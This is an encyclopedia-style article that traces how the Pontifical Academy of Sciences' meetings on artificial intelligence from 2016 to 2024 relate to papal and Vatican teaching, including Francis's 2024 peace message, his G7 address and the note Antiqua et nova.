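# The Pontifical Academy of Sciences and papal teaching on artificial intelligence

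## The academy and its meetings on AI, 2016 to 2023

The Pontifical Academy of Sciences is the Vatican's scientific academy. Its eighty or so members are researchers from many countries, of any religion or none, who meet in the Casina Pio IV, a sixteenth-century villa in the Vatican Gardens. In late 2016 the academy held a two-day workshop there on artificial intelligence with neuroscientists, philosophers and the heads of research at two large AI laboratories. Popes made the subject a main theme only later. Francis, pope from 2013 to 2025, addressed it in a peace message and a speech to the G7 in 2024, and his successor Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to it in May 2026. This sequence suggests that the scientists informed the popes' teaching, but testing that requires looking at the documents, dates and people involved, and first at what kind of body the academy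 is.

### What the academy is

The academy descends from the Accademia dei Lincei, the "academy of lynxes", which the young Roman prince Federico Cesi founded in 1603 and which Galileo joined. That society collapsed after Cesi's death. Pius IX revived it in 1847, and Pius XI gave it its present name in 1936. An encyclopedia article, INTERS's *Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (2002), describes the academy as an independent body within the Holy See that plans its own work and has freedom of research, with funding from the Holy See. Under its statutes, the academy exists to advance mathematics and the natural sciences, including physics, and to examine the questions about knowledge that arise from them.

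The academicians elect new colleagues for their scientific work and moral character, and the pope then appoints them for life. Francis added five in March 2025, according to National Catholic Register's *Pope Francis Appoints NASA Scientist, Chinese Biologist to Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (2025). Members need not be Catholic. The Holy See Press Office calls the academy "non-sectarian in its choice of members", and its members have included the physicist Stephen Hawking, a self-proclaimed atheist, and the Swiss microbiologist Werner Arber, a Protestant who was president in 2016. The pope picks the president from among the members, and a council and a chancellor help run the academy. The chancellor in 2016 was Bishop Marcelo Sánchez Sorondo. By 2024 the economist Joachim von Braun was president and Cardinal Peter Turkson was chancellor.

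The academy has no share in the magisterium, the authority to teach Catholics, which belongs to the pope and the bishops. It elects members for their scientific work, including atheists. According to the Jesuit magazine America (2021), pontifical academies exist to signal the Church's support for a field and to gather its scholars. The proceedings of the 2016 workshop, *Power and Limits of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Battro and Dehaene (2017), open with a notice that the papers give "only the points of view of the participants". A paper from an academy meeting therefore expresses the views of its author, and a final statement expresses the views of the people who signed it, rather than an official position of the Church.

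### The neighbouring bodies and the ranks of papal text

The Pontifical Academy for Life, a separate academy for bioethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020. Its members too may be of any religion, but Catholic News Agency reports that its statutes require them to conform with Church teaching. The Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, which John Paul II founded in 1994, covers economics, sociology, law and politics, and under the statutes that EWTN quotes it does so "in the light of the social doctrine of the Church". The Academy of Sciences has neither doctrinal condition, which gives it more freedom but probably a less natural route into a papal text. Some dicasteries, the departments of the Vatican's central administration, issue teaching documents with the pope's approval.

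Papal and Vatican texts differ in weight. A speech to a particular audience ranks lowest. A message, written for an occasion such as the annual World Day of Peace, ranks next. A note comes from a dicastery, or Vatican department, and draws its authority from the pope's approval, as *Antiqua et nova* (2025), the Vatican's note on AI, did. An encyclical, a formal letter from the pope on doctrine or social questions, outranks all three. The order of messages and notes is only approximate, since a message carries the pope's own signature and a note may treat doctrine at greater length. The Second Vatican Council also told Catholics to weigh a papal teaching by how often the pope repeats it and how he words it, so a theme repeated across many speeches can gain more weight than any single speech would give it.

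### Three tests of influence

If the academy shaped any of these texts, there should be evidence of it. The text or its footnotes may cite an academy meeting or publication. Someone who took part in the academy's work may also have drafted the papal text, advised on it or presented it. Or the text may share content with the academy's work that has no likelier source.

Citation is the strongest evidence that the academy influenced papal teaching, and the easiest to check, but popes cite sparingly and mostly cite other popes, so its absence proves little. An overlap in the people involved shows only that there was an opportunity for influence. Similar content is the evidence most easily misused. By 2016 newspapers were widely reporting fears about robots and jobs, so a pope could have come to share those fears without the academy's meetings at the Casina Pio IV. A shared unusual proposal or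 phrase would be much stronger evidence.

In June 2024, Francis told participants in a conference on generative AI that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was quoting Stephen Hawking, an academician who had signed the academy's 2016 statement on AI. But the quotation does not show that the academy influenced Francis. Aleteia (2024) reported that it came from a BBC interview, which Hawking gave in 2014, two years before the academy's workshop. The statement he later signed at the Vatican is much calmer.

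### The workshop of 2016

The academy hosted the workshop "Power and Limits of Artificial Intelligence" from 30 November to 1 December 2016. Antonio Battro, an Argentine specialist in education, and Stanislas Dehaene, a cognitive neuroscientist at the Collège de France and a member of the academy, edited the proceedings. The academy had convened a working group on big data in November 2015, but the workshop's origins were in brain science. The prospectus accompanying the proceedings refers back to meetings on neuroplasticity and education in 2011 and on neuroscience and the human person in 2012, then raises the question of whether artificial systems can mimic every aspect of brain function. One part of the proceedings considers whether machines could capture supposed human prerogatives, including reasoning, creativity, consciousness and ethics.

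Angelus News (2016), carrying a Catholic News Agency report, listed Hawking, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yann LeCun of Facebook among the scheduled speakers. Of the three, it described a talk only by Hassabis, on the first day, titled "Towards Artificial General Intelligence". The report therefore does not confirm that Hawking or LeCun spoke, though LeCun was present and gave the reporter an interview. Dehaene spoke on the second day about whether machines could be conscious. Hassabis told Rome Reports' *Vatican analyzes the difference between humans and robots amidst AI advancements* (2016) that this was his second visit. By 2024 he was a member of the academy.

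Hawking's part in the workshop is the least clear. He had come to Rome for the academy's plenary session on science and sustainability, which began on 25 November. He lectured there on the origin of the universe, according to Rome Reports' *Stephen Hawking speaks on the origin of the universe at the Vatican* (2016). He met Francis on 28 November. On 1 December, the workshop's second day, he went to the Gemelli hospital in Rome for checks, according to Reuters' *Stephen Hawking hospitalised in Rome for checks* (2016). The proceedings include a one-page comment by him on the ethics of AI, and his name appears under the final statement. He may have delivered the comment in person on the first day, but neither of the two press reports from the workshop describes him doing so.

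The participants disagreed on the matters of most concern to the Church. Dominique Lambert, of the University of Namur in Belgium, told Rome Reports that machines cannot make moral decisions and that it was important to restore the unique place of human beings. Dehaene told Catholic News Agency that he did not know whether AI had any limit. He had no objection in principle to a machine making ethical judgements like a person's, but saw difficulty in how to achieve this. Dehaene is among the signatories of the final statement, but Lambert is not.

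### What the signatories agreed

The Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Final Statement of the Workshop* (2016) is about a page long and has twenty signatories (the list has twenty-one entries because the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke appears twice). Nine give an affiliation in neuroscience, psychology or cognitive science. Three worked on AI: Hassabis, LeCun and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University. The only churchman is Sánchez Sorondo, the chancellor. The text contains no theology and does not mention the soul, creation or any pope.

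The signatories noted that researchers were working on abilities "that define us as humans", including language, learning from a single example, judging one's own confidence and conceiving goals. They called the progress impressive, but found that AI was still far from human and lacked an overarching mathematical framework. They were judging the systems of 2016, and did not claim that any of these abilities would always be beyond machines. The text contains nothing like Lambert's claim about moral decisions.

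The section on dangers covers the economy at greatest length. The signatories wrote, without giving figures, that millions of jobs were already going to computerized devices and that gaps in income and knowledge were widening as a result. They also warned that, with AI in the hands of companies, "the revenues of intelligence" might no longer reach people equitably. They devoted one sentence to military AI, warning of a new and costly arms race, but did not call for a ban on autonomous weapons or discuss who should decide to kill. They also worried that intelligent assistants might have unknown effects on children's developing brains and that people might lose motivation wherever AI was better than they were.

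The document mentions long-term risk twice but does not warn of human extinction. Its opening paragraph places AI in a long trend towards automation that "may ultimately challenge the place of humans in society". Further down, the signatories wrote that "no evidence suggests the imminent emergence of a run-away intelligence with a will". LeCun expressed the same view more bluntly to Catholic News Agency, calling robot takeover a matter for philosophical discussion and not an immediate problem. Hawking could sign without contradicting his BBC interview because the sentence only concerns "imminent" emergence.

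The recommendations are more specific than the diagnosis. Under them, governments should treat AI as a major industrial revolution and take new measures to manage it. Scientists and engineers have a primary responsibility for making their systems safe. Outside civil boards should repeatedly and openly evaluate all such technologies, including military ones. The goals that designers set a system to optimize need special attention because they may produce biased or inhuman results. Software might also have to pass ethical and safety tests before release, much as cars pass crash tests. The proposals for outside boards and pre-release testing are the kind of detail needed for the test of shared content, because they were less common in 2016 than alarm about jobs.

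The signatories welcomed companies that set up in-house ethics boards or joined non-profit bodies to work out best practice. This recommendation looks a little convenient for two of them, Hassabis and LeCun. That week, Hassabis had told Catholic News Agency about the ethics board he had established at his company, and LeCun about the industry partnership on AI he had helped to found. The next sentence calls for external boards, which offsets this to some degree.

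### Democracy in 2018, robots in 2019

Very little is known about the workshop "Artificial Intelligence and Democracy", held at the Casina Pio IV in March 2018. *Vatican conference on robotics and artificial intelligence* (Gomes, 2019), an article on the Vatican's news site, mentions it briefly, and the acknowledgements of a later book mention it alongside the 2016 meeting. Neither source names an organiser, a speaker or a conclusion. *Science for Sustainability and Wellbeing in the Anthropocene* (Pontifical Academy of Sciences, 2024), the programme of the academy's 2024 plenary, lists the academy's earlier work on AI but omits the workshop. This is too little evidence to judge whether the workshop had any influence.

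The conference of 16 and 17 May 2019 is much better documented. The Academy of Sciences and the Academy of Social Sciences jointly organised it under the title "Robotics, AI and Humanity: Science, Ethics, and Policy". The agenda reflected this partnership, and brain science had become one theme among several. Gomes lists the changing character of warfare, the risks to peace and development, and relations between people and robots, with attention to differences between rich and poor countries and between the young and the old.

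*Robotics, AI, and Humanity* is an open-access Springer book of twenty-two chapters, edited by von Braun, Sánchez Sorondo, the sociologist Margaret Archer and Gregory Reichberg of the Peace Research Institute Oslo. The publisher's record dates the hardcover to 13 February 2021. The editors' introduction draws partly on the conference's concluding statement, but it also summarises the chapters and cites publications from 2020, so it does not show exactly what the participants agreed in May 2019.

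The editors report open disagreement about consciousness. Dehaene and two co-authors argue that a machine able to broadcast selected information across its whole system and monitor its own computations would behave as if it were conscious. The philosopher Markus Gabriel flatly disagrees, and the neuroscientist Wolf Singer finds the discussion premature. Most contributors hold that robots are not persons and should not have rights, though Archer makes a case for friendship between humans and AI robots. The discussion also includes theology, which was absent in 2016. Sánchez Sorondo argues that a robot is an instrument, unable to possess a spiritual soul or to choose a purpose other than the one its makers gave it, and the introduction presents this as the Christian position. A later papal text making the same argument would be weak evidence of the academy's influence, because the argument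 rests on Aristotle and on a doctrine of the soul that every Vatican theologian knows.

Much of the economic and regulatory part reworks the 2016 statement, sometimes word for word, with small but significant changes. According to the 2016 statement, AI "will soon raise important concerns" for the economy unless someone steers it to public benefit; according to the book, it "may raise" them. The 2016 statement described millions of jobs as already lost, whereas the book's editors write that jobs may be lost and concede that reliable estimates are lacking. The wording on safety tests is stronger in the book, where they "should become" a condition for releasing software rather than "could become" one. The book also repeats the list of human-defining abilities under research but omits the reassurance about run-away intelligence. The editors write instead that ethical and safety questions have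 become pressing.

The new material is about poverty, tax and war. Von Braun and his co-author Heike Baumüller think robot rights get too much attention and the effects of AI on poor people too little. The editors point out that states charge income tax on human labour but not on the work of robots, which amounts to a subsidy for replacing workers. They suggest that redistributed profits could pay for retraining. Kai-Fu Lee proposes a stipend for people who do care work, community service or education. The editors look to the United Nations and to long negotiations, like those on trade, for rules between states.

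On lethal autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without direct human intervention, the book goes well beyond the one sentence of 2016. The editors write that, given "the present state of technical competence" and for the foreseeable future, no such system should operate unsupervised. They also write that humans must remain accountable for what happens on any battlefield. A reader could take the first demand as leaving room for better weapons to operate unsupervised. But in their chapter, Reichberg and Henrik Syse set out moral objections that no engineering would remove, including that being killed by a machine violates human dignity. They also give the opposing case, that a robot free of fear and anger might judge better than a soldier.

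### A gap, and the question of Francis

The Pontifical Academy of Sciences' programme for 2024 lists no meeting on AI between 2020 and 2023. It lists a plenary on the pandemic in October 2020 and, from June 2022 onwards, workshops on climate, oceans, cancer, food crises and other subjects. The closest to AI were a meeting on quantum science in November 2023 and one on the ethics of neurotechnology that December. The programme is incomplete, since it omits the 2018 workshop, and it lists nothing for 2021. It could have missed a small meeting on AI but probably not a major one, because the 2024 plenary was itself partly about AI and its planners had good reason to mention earlier work.

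Other parts of the Vatican also worked on AI in those years, through the Rome Call and the Minerva Dialogues, a series of meetings between technology leaders and Church thinkers. In October 2021 the Vatican hosted about a hundred academics, diplomats and journalists at the Cancelleria palace in Rome for a conference on AI and the idea of the human person. A report in America (2021) called it the second Vatican event on AI, counting the Academy for Life's workshop of February 2020 as the first and leaving out all three meetings at the Casina Pio IV. The mistake suggests that the academy's work had made little impression even on people who cover the Vatican, though it is not evidence about what papal drafters read.

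Francis addressed the academy's plenary on 28 November 2016, two days before the workshop opened. According to Glatz's *Pope Francis meets Stephen Hawking at Vatican science conference*, his theme was that humanity does not own creation and has no right to pillage it. DW's *Pope meets physicist Stephen Hawking* (2016) adds that he urged researchers to work free of political, economic and ideological interests. Neither report says he mentioned AI. Battro and Dehaene printed a passage on biodiversity from this address at the front of their proceedings.

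The 2019 robotics conference followed the same pattern. Writing as it opened, Gomes illustrated the pope's interest in the subject with his January 2018 message to the World Economic Forum in Davos and his 2015 encyclical *Laudato si'*, but mentioned no papal address to the participants. The "Message from Pope Francis" in the Springer volume is his prayer intention for November 2020, eighteen months after the conference, and not a greeting to it. No papal citation of the 2016, 2018 or 2019 meeting is known from these years.

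Towards the end of their introduction, von Braun and colleagues in turn support their case for corporate standards with Francis's call for an "algorethics", an ethics for the design of algorithms. They cite a speech of February 2020 that Francis had prepared for the Pontifical Academy for Life.

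## Francis's statements on AI, 2019 to 2024

The speech on "algorethics" came out of work that Francis had requested from the Pontifical Academy for Life. In January 2019 he wrote to that academy on its twenty-fifth anniversary and invited it to reflect on "emerging and converging" technologies. No similar request to the Academy of Sciences is known.

### The Pontifical Academy for Life and the Rome Call

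The Academy for Life held its assembly the following month, from 25 to 27 February. The theme was "Roboethics: Humans, machines and health", according to the Holy See Press Office's *Audience with the participants in the Plenary Assembly* (2019). In his *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the Plenary Assembly* (2019), Francis said the term "artificial intelligence" risked being misleading, because useful machines remain "qualitatively distant" from human knowledge and action. He also denied that anyone could explain consciousness by adding up the parts and functions of the body, though he thought brain research gave theologians new clues. Five years later, Aleteia quoted him asking whether people should go on calling "intelligent" something that is not. The 2019 speech came three months before the Academy of Sciences' robotics conference, so it cannot have drawn on that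 conference.

The next assembly, in February 2020, was about AI itself. At its presentation to the press, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, the president of the Academy for Life, said that "those directly concerned" had also invited his academy to take up the subject, but he did not name them. The Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020) records different views of the danger from Paglia and the Franciscan friar Paolo Benanti, one of his academy's experts, who spoke alongside him. Paglia listed an "explosion of intelligence" with nuclear and ecological disaster as ways humanity could destroy itself. Benanti thought AI would not lead to the apocalypse but might mean "the end of the middle class". His view is closer to that of the Academy of Sciences' scientists in 2016, who did not expect a runaway intelligence and wrote mostly about jobs.

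On 28 February the Academy for Life signed the Rome Call together with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry, the original signatories listed in the University of Notre Dame's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics*. The text, published as the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020), has six principles:

- Transparency: AI systems must in principle be explainable.
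- Inclusion: developers must consider the needs of all human beings.
- Responsibility: those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly.
- Impartiality: nobody should build bias into a system or act on it.
- Reliability: systems must work reliably.
- Security and privacy: systems must be secure and respect their users' privacy.

The signatories also wanted people to know when they are dealing with a machine. They proposed considering a "duty of explanation", which would let people learn the logic and purpose behind an algorithm's decisions. They asked for new regulation of riskier technologies such as facial recognition.

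The Call is not binding. Paglia described it as a document of shared commitments that his academy had proposed, not as one of its official texts. Fortune (2020) expected critics to find it vague and lacking in enforcement mechanisms, and noted that Facebook, Google and Amazon had not signed. Two of those companies had sent prominent researchers, LeCun and Hassabis, to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' 2016 workshop, so the two academies were to some extent talking to different parts of the industry. Catholic News Agency reported that the Vatican's children's hospital announced a project that same week with IBM, one of the signatories, on a database for paediatric research. Paglia said that his academy was not sponsoring anything or entering exclusive partnerships.

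Paglia also read out the speech that Francis had prepared for the day, published as *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly* (2020). In it Francis complained that a select few know everything about the users of digital services, while the users know nothing about those few. He thought that trusting developers' moral sense was not enough, and called for "intermediate social bodies" to express the ethical concerns of users and educators. These bodies only loosely resemble the outside civil boards that the academy's signatories had proposed in 2016. Those boards were to evaluate particular technologies, including military ones. And "intermediate bodies" is an old term in Catholic social doctrine for the associations that stand between individuals and the state.

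At the press conference, Benanti had explained "algor-ethics" as a way to make judgements of good and bad computable by expressing ethical values in numbers that a machine can use. Francis used the term more loosely, to mean a shared review of how people integrate technology into their lives. He had already spoken of it in November 2019, at a congress on protecting children online.

### Seminars with the technology industry

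In September 2019 two Vatican departments, Cardinal Peter Turkson's dicastery for human development and Cardinal Gianfranco Ravasi's council for culture, organised a seminar on "The Common Good in the Digital Age". Executives from Facebook, Mozilla and Western Digital attended, along with Nobel laureates, regulators and venture capitalists (Pullella, *Pope urges Silicon Valley to avoid slide toward new "barbarism"*, Reuters, 2019). In his *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to the Participants in the Seminar* (2019), Francis warned of a return to barbarism under "the law of the strongest" if technology became an enemy of the common good. He said robots might end dangerous and repetitive work, or might put thousands of people out of work for the sake of profit. He added, in a line he would use again, that technological progress that caused growing inequality would not be real progress.

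Turkson is the only person who clearly links this work to the Academy of Sciences, but in 2019 he headed a different part of the Vatican and did not become the Academy's chancellor until later.

The Dicastery for Culture and Education organises the Minerva Dialogues in Rome every year, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Audience with participants in the "Minerva Dialogues" meeting* (2023). In his *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"* (2023), given on 27 March, Francis welcomed a consensus on "inclusion, transparency, security, equity, privacy and reliability". He did not mention the Rome Call, but his list covers five of its six principles, if equity stands for impartiality. The sixth is responsibility, and he had asked developers to act responsibly two sentences earlier.

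Francis proposed human dignity as the main test for any new technology, and applied it to software that judges people on their records. He raised the familiar objection that such data may carry society's prejudices. He also argued that a person's past behaviour should not be used to deny them the chance to change, an objection that would hold even if the data were unbiased. On this view, using a system could wrong the person it assessed even if it predicted quite accurately who tends to reoffend. Francis made the same argument in both of his major AI texts of 2024.

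Journalists covered Francis's work on AI through these meetings rather than the academy's. O'Connell (2021), writing in the magazine America, called an October 2021 conference only the second Vatican event on AI. Bishop Paul Tighe, of the council for culture, and the German ambassador organized it. In June 2024 the Boston public broadcaster GBH (2024) explained why the pope was speaking about AI and traced his work on it to the principles drawn up with companies like Microsoft.

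### The peace message for 2024

The Vatican announced in August 2023 that the next World Day of Peace, on 1 January 2024, would be about AI (McLellan, 2023, *Pope's peace day message to focus on ethical concerns over AI*). Francis signed the message, *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (2023), on 8 December, for publication before that day.

Francis begins by praising science and technology as products of an intelligence that God gave to human beings, and he credits them with curing countless ills. But he says technology is never neutral, because its makers' values and interests shape it. He prefers to speak of "forms of intelligence" in the plural, since each system imitates only some functions of the human mind and the gap between machine and person is "unbridgeable". He concludes that nobody can assume in advance that AI will be good for humanity or for peace, because that depends on who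 owns it, what they want from it and where they use it. He does not think it enough to presume that developers will act ethically, and he wants stronger or new bodies to examine the ethical issues and protect the rights of people who use AI or are affected by it. This is closer to the academy's civil boards of 2016 than his 2020 speech was, but he does not say that the bodies should be independent of the companies or evaluate each system. His note at that point cites the Minerva Dialogues.

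Most of the dangers Francis lists were already visible in 2023. Text generators "hallucinate", which matters when someone uses them for disinformation. Automated systems could determine who gets a mortgage, a job or asylum, and systemic errors in them could multiply and cause social injustice. Surveillance and social credit schemes rank citizens. Workers may lose their jobs while a few people take most of the gains. Francis sees the technocratic paradigm behind all these dangers, his term for deciding such questions only by efficiency, control and profit. He calls instead for a "sense of limit" and writes that people who try to overcome every limit through technology risk losing control over themselves.

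Francis is fairly cautious about weapons. He says autonomous weapons can never be morally responsible, so there must be "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight" of them, but he does not ask for a ban. In the academy's 2021 book, the editors had also demanded supervision. However, states had been discussing human control of such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, so a Vatican drafter could have reached the idea without the book.

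The most specific proposal comes near the end, where Francis urges states to adopt "a binding international treaty" on the development and use of AI. He says the treaty should encourage good practice as well as prevent harm, and that the poor and powerless should have a voice in the debate. He does not say what it would forbid, who would enforce it or what would happen to a state that stayed out. The academy's book had similarly looked to the UN and to long negotiations for rules between states. By late 2023, though, the UN had an advisory body on AI and the European Union had agreed on an AI law, so any adviser could have raised the subject of international regulation.

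The message has sixteen notes. Two cite the Second Vatican Council, and the other fourteen cite Francis: his encyclicals and an exhortation, his 2018 message to Davos, and his speeches to the September 2019 seminar, the Academy for Life in 2020 and the Minerva Dialogues. The notes do not cite the Academy of Sciences or any other scientific body or living author. They include a Vatican meeting only if Francis had addressed it on a relevant subject. He is not known to have spoken to the Academy of Sciences about AI before September 2024, so its absence from the notes does not show that nobody had read its work.

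The message draws more on the Academy for Life than its notes indicate. A passage on algorithms that extract data to control "mental and relational habits" for commercial or political purposes repeats the 2020 speech almost word for word but has no note there. Francis also recommends "ethics by design", a phrase from the Rome Call, alongside algor-ethics.

A further clue is that the Holy See Press Office (2023) introduces none of the people who presented the message to the press on 14 December as a member of the academy. It lists Cardinal Michael Czerny, who headed the dicastery for human development; the Dominican theologian Riccardo Lufrani; the computer scientist Barbara Caputo of the Polytechnic of Turin; and Mathieu Guillermin of the Catholic University of Lyon. Czerny's presentation, *The 2024 Peace Message* (2023), treats AI as a "sign of the times", the Church's expression for a new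 human reality that it must interpret in the light of the Gospel.

### The G7 address

On 14 June 2024 Francis became the first pope to address a G7 summit, at Borgo Egnazia in southern Italy. The US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) reports in *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* that he read out only part of his five-page text because of time limits. The whole text went into the official record and appears in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024).

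Francis calls AI "above all else a tool", whose benefit or harm depends on its use. He qualifies this heavily because an AI system can adapt to its task and make its own choices in pursuing a goal, whereas a knife stays under the control of the person holding it. The usual rule that users are responsible for how they use a tool therefore does not fully cover AI.

Francis distinguishes choosing from deciding. A machine makes a "technical choice" among several possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistical inference. A person can also decide, which means weighing a matter practically and taking responsibility for others. Francis connects this ability with *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom. He wants people always to make the decisions, and he says human dignity depends on people keeping control over the choices programs make.

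Francis's example is software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The program estimates the chance of a new crime from categories such as type of offence, behaviour in prison, ethnic origin and credit rating. Francis says the program may in practice determine the outcome, even though the judge formally decides, and that an old parking fine could count against someone who has since changed. The example makes the distinction useful even to readers who doubt the philosophy behind it. Dehaene, for example, had seen no objection in principle to a machine making ethical judgements like a person's. Francis assumes that position is false more than he argues against it.

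He went further on weapons than he had in December, asking leaders to reconsider the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons "and ultimately ban their use". He added, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) noted that he did not explicitly repeat the call for a treaty, though he told the politicians that creating the conditions for good use of AI was their job.

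The technical passages are weaker. Francis says that generative AI searches big data for information and assembles it in the requested style, so "reinforcing" would be a better name than "generative". But a language model produces text from patterns it learned in training and need not look anything up. His claim that such systems develop no new analyses is also out of date. His worry that students will take a much-repeated notion for a true one is still reasonable despite both mistakes. Hassabis or another AI researcher would probably have corrected the description, so the error is slight evidence that nobody showed the draft to the academy's specialists.

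This speech has eighteen notes. Six refer to the peace message and three to the 2020 speech to the Academy for Life. Francis also cites Paul VI on automation, the doctrinal declaration *Dignitas infinita* and his own encyclicals. Unlike in December, he names secular thinkers: the German anthropologist Arnold Gehlen, with whom he disagrees, and the media theorists Marshall McLuhan and John Culkin. He praises the Rome Call by name in the body of the speech. The Academy of Sciences is again absent, which is slightly more significant this time because whoever prepared the notes was willing to look beyond papal documents.

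### Who advised Francis

Neither text names a drafter. One Italian commentary, *PAPA AL G7/ E intelligenza artificiale*, took it as clear that someone with technical knowledge had written large parts of the G7 speech. This was a guess from the content, and popes commonly use drafters anyway.

More is known about Benanti than about any other adviser. He studied engineering before joining the Franciscans and teaches moral theology at the Pontifical Gregorian University. In an Associated Press profile carried by America magazine in January 2024, he said he helped "better clarify the more technical terms for the Holy Father" when they met. The agency reported that his knowledge was useful for a 2023 meeting between Francis and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Benanti also sat on the UN's advisory body on AI and headed an Italian government commission on AI and journalism, so he had connections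 to both the Vatican and the government hosting the G7.

Reports often call him the pope's adviser, as USCCB's *AI: Pope expresses concern over 'technocratic' future* did in June 2024. He rejected the description in an interview with Heuer (2025), *The Pope's AI guru on the human impact of tech*, calling it a media misunderstanding. He said he was "only a consultant", one of the professors whom the pope appoints to write documents when the Holy See has a specific question. The magazine gives Francis's age at the time as 86, which would put the interview before the G7 summit, so his denial may not apply to the speech there.

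A sidebar in Heuer's magazine sets sentences by Benanti next to sentences from the G7 address. Most of the pairs are too general to prove much, since any Catholic ethicist might say that human dignity needs protecting. A better match is Francis's phrase "techno-human condition", since Benanti has a book subtitled *The Techno-Human Condition*. The American scholars Braden Allenby and Daniel Sarewitz had already used the phrase as a book title in 2011, but it is rare in papal prose. Benanti had also said at the 2020 press conference that people choose by good and evil and machines by "the numerical values of data". This evidence, together with algor-ethics and his documented meetings with Francis, makes it likely that his ideas reached the speech, whether or not he wrote any of it. There is no comparable evidence for any member of the Academy of Sciences.

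### The academy's plenary of September 2024

The academy returned to AI that autumn at its plenary session of 23 to 25 September, titled "Science for Sustainability and Wellbeing in the Anthropocene: Opportunities, Challenges, and AI". The term Anthropocene describes the present as an age in which human activity has lasting effects on the whole planet. The planners asked whether AI would worsen those effects or help to manage them.

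The programme of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences has one session mainly about AI. Hassabis was to speak on scientific discovery, and Professor Dignum of Umeå University, a specialist in responsible AI, on looking "beyond the AI hype". Other speakers were to cover AI in drug development and marine science. On the first evening, the French and German embassies held a panel on AI regulation with the academy and the Dicastery for Culture and Education. Tighe, by then an archbishop, moderated the panel, and Hassabis was among the speakers. The academy's scientists finally shared a platform on AI with an official who had been organising the Vatican's other meetings.

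Francis was due to receive the academicians that morning but cancelled because of a mild flu, according to Catholic Review's *Prevent use of AI to influence public opinion, voting, pope says* (2024). The Holy See Press Office published his speech in *Audience with the participants in the Plenary Assembly* (2024). In it he thanked the academy for choosing its two themes. He wrote that AI could help medicine and the environment but could also harm children and vulnerable adults, and that governments and others needed to prevent its use to manipulate opinion, consumers and elections.

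Francis drew openly on the academy when he discussed the Anthropocene. He credited the late academician Paul Crutzen with describing the age, and his drafter evidently used the academy's concept note for the programme. The note referred to "increasingly dramatic consequences for nature and for people", especially through the climate crisis and loss of biodiversity. Francis used the same sentence, with "human beings" in place of "people". This is the clearest case in these years of a papal text on a subject connected with AI using the academy's wording.

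On AI itself, Francis mostly quoted his own earlier statements. The only passage he quoted at length comes from his peace message, which says that technology that aggravates inequality cannot count as true progress. He had said much the same to Turkson's seminar in 2019, and the message cites that speech. The academy's planners in turn quoted Francis, opening their programme with a long extract from his G7 address.

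Francis also wrote that he was pleased the academy was working "to propose appropriate regulations" for AI. He may have taken this from the concept note too, whose planned topics include "regulatory options to address risks". The note lists the academy's 2016 and 2019 AI meetings in a footnote, but Francis mentions neither.

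## Antiqua et Nova and its sources, January 2025

Four months after Francis wrote to the academy about AI, two Vatican departments cited his speech in *Antiqua et nova*, a document on how human and artificial intelligence differ and how people should use AI. The document has 117 numbered paragraphs and 215 notes, and the citation is in note 85.

### Authority and purpose

The dicasteries for doctrine and for culture and education issued the note together on 28 January 2025, the feast of Thomas Aquinas. Their prefects, Cardinals Víctor Manuel Fernández and José Tolentino de Mendonça, signed it along with two secretaries, Armando Matteo and Paul Tighe. According to the closing formula in the Vatican press office's edition, Francis approved the note at an audience on 14 January and ordered its publication.

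This is the ordinary form of papal approval, so the text remains an act of the two dicasteries and not of the pope. But under *Donum veritatis*, a 1990 instruction from the doctrine office, that office's documents share in the pope's ordinary magisterium if he expressly approves them, as he did here.

Alexander Filipović, a social ethicist at the University of Vienna, calls *Antiqua et Nova* a "doctrinal note". *AI and the Vatican*, a commentary on the INTERS site, describes it as unlike the doctrine office's usual notes because its main purpose is to orient believers and non-believers, not to correct errors. Both descriptions fit, because the first half is mostly settled Catholic teaching about the human person, and the second half applies that teaching to schools, hospitals, war and other fields, which the dicasteries admit they do not cover exhaustively.

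In *Bishop Tighe*, a Vatican News interview that the bishops' conference of England and Wales (CBCEW) republished, Tighe said *Antiqua et Nova* came when it did because ChatGPT had made AI available to ordinary users, teachers were asking how AI would affect education, and bishops visiting Rome wanted guidance.

### Performing tasks and thinking

*Antiqua et Nova* begins by arguing that "intelligence" does not mean the same thing in humans and machines, though people who compare the two tend to assume it does (no. 10). AI researchers define intelligence by function, so a system is intelligent if it gives the right responses. The Turing test uses this definition. A machine passes if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's, regardless of how it arrived at its responses (no. 11).

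*Antiqua et Nova* describes human intelligence as a faculty of the whole person. Following Aquinas, it distinguishes *ratio*, step-by-step reasoning, from *intellectus*, the direct grasp of truth on which reasoning depends. In its account, both work through a body, develop in relationships with others and are directed towards truth beyond any practical use. It says AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think" (no. 12). A footnote allows people to say that machines think, if by "think" they mean calculate.

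Nos. 30 to 35 make the contrast more concrete. A person's mind develops through sensation, emotion and social interaction, whereas a machine-learning system performs computations on data, some of which records human experience. People can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset in a way that no device working only with data can match. The dicasteries also object on moral grounds to equating the two, because anyone who does so may start to value people by the work they can do (no. 34). They would rather call AI a product of human intelligence than an artificial form of it.

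Only some of this is a claim about current technology. The dicasteries write that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment (no. 32), and later systems could prove them wrong. But they add in a footnote that even a future general AI that appeared truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature". That follows from their definition, so no test result could count against it, but it also gives no guidance about what machines will be able to do. Their description of current systems as "narrow", each with a limited function (no. 8), was already dated in January 2025, when a single chatbot could translate, write software and answer questions on most subjects.

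### Objections to the account of intelligence

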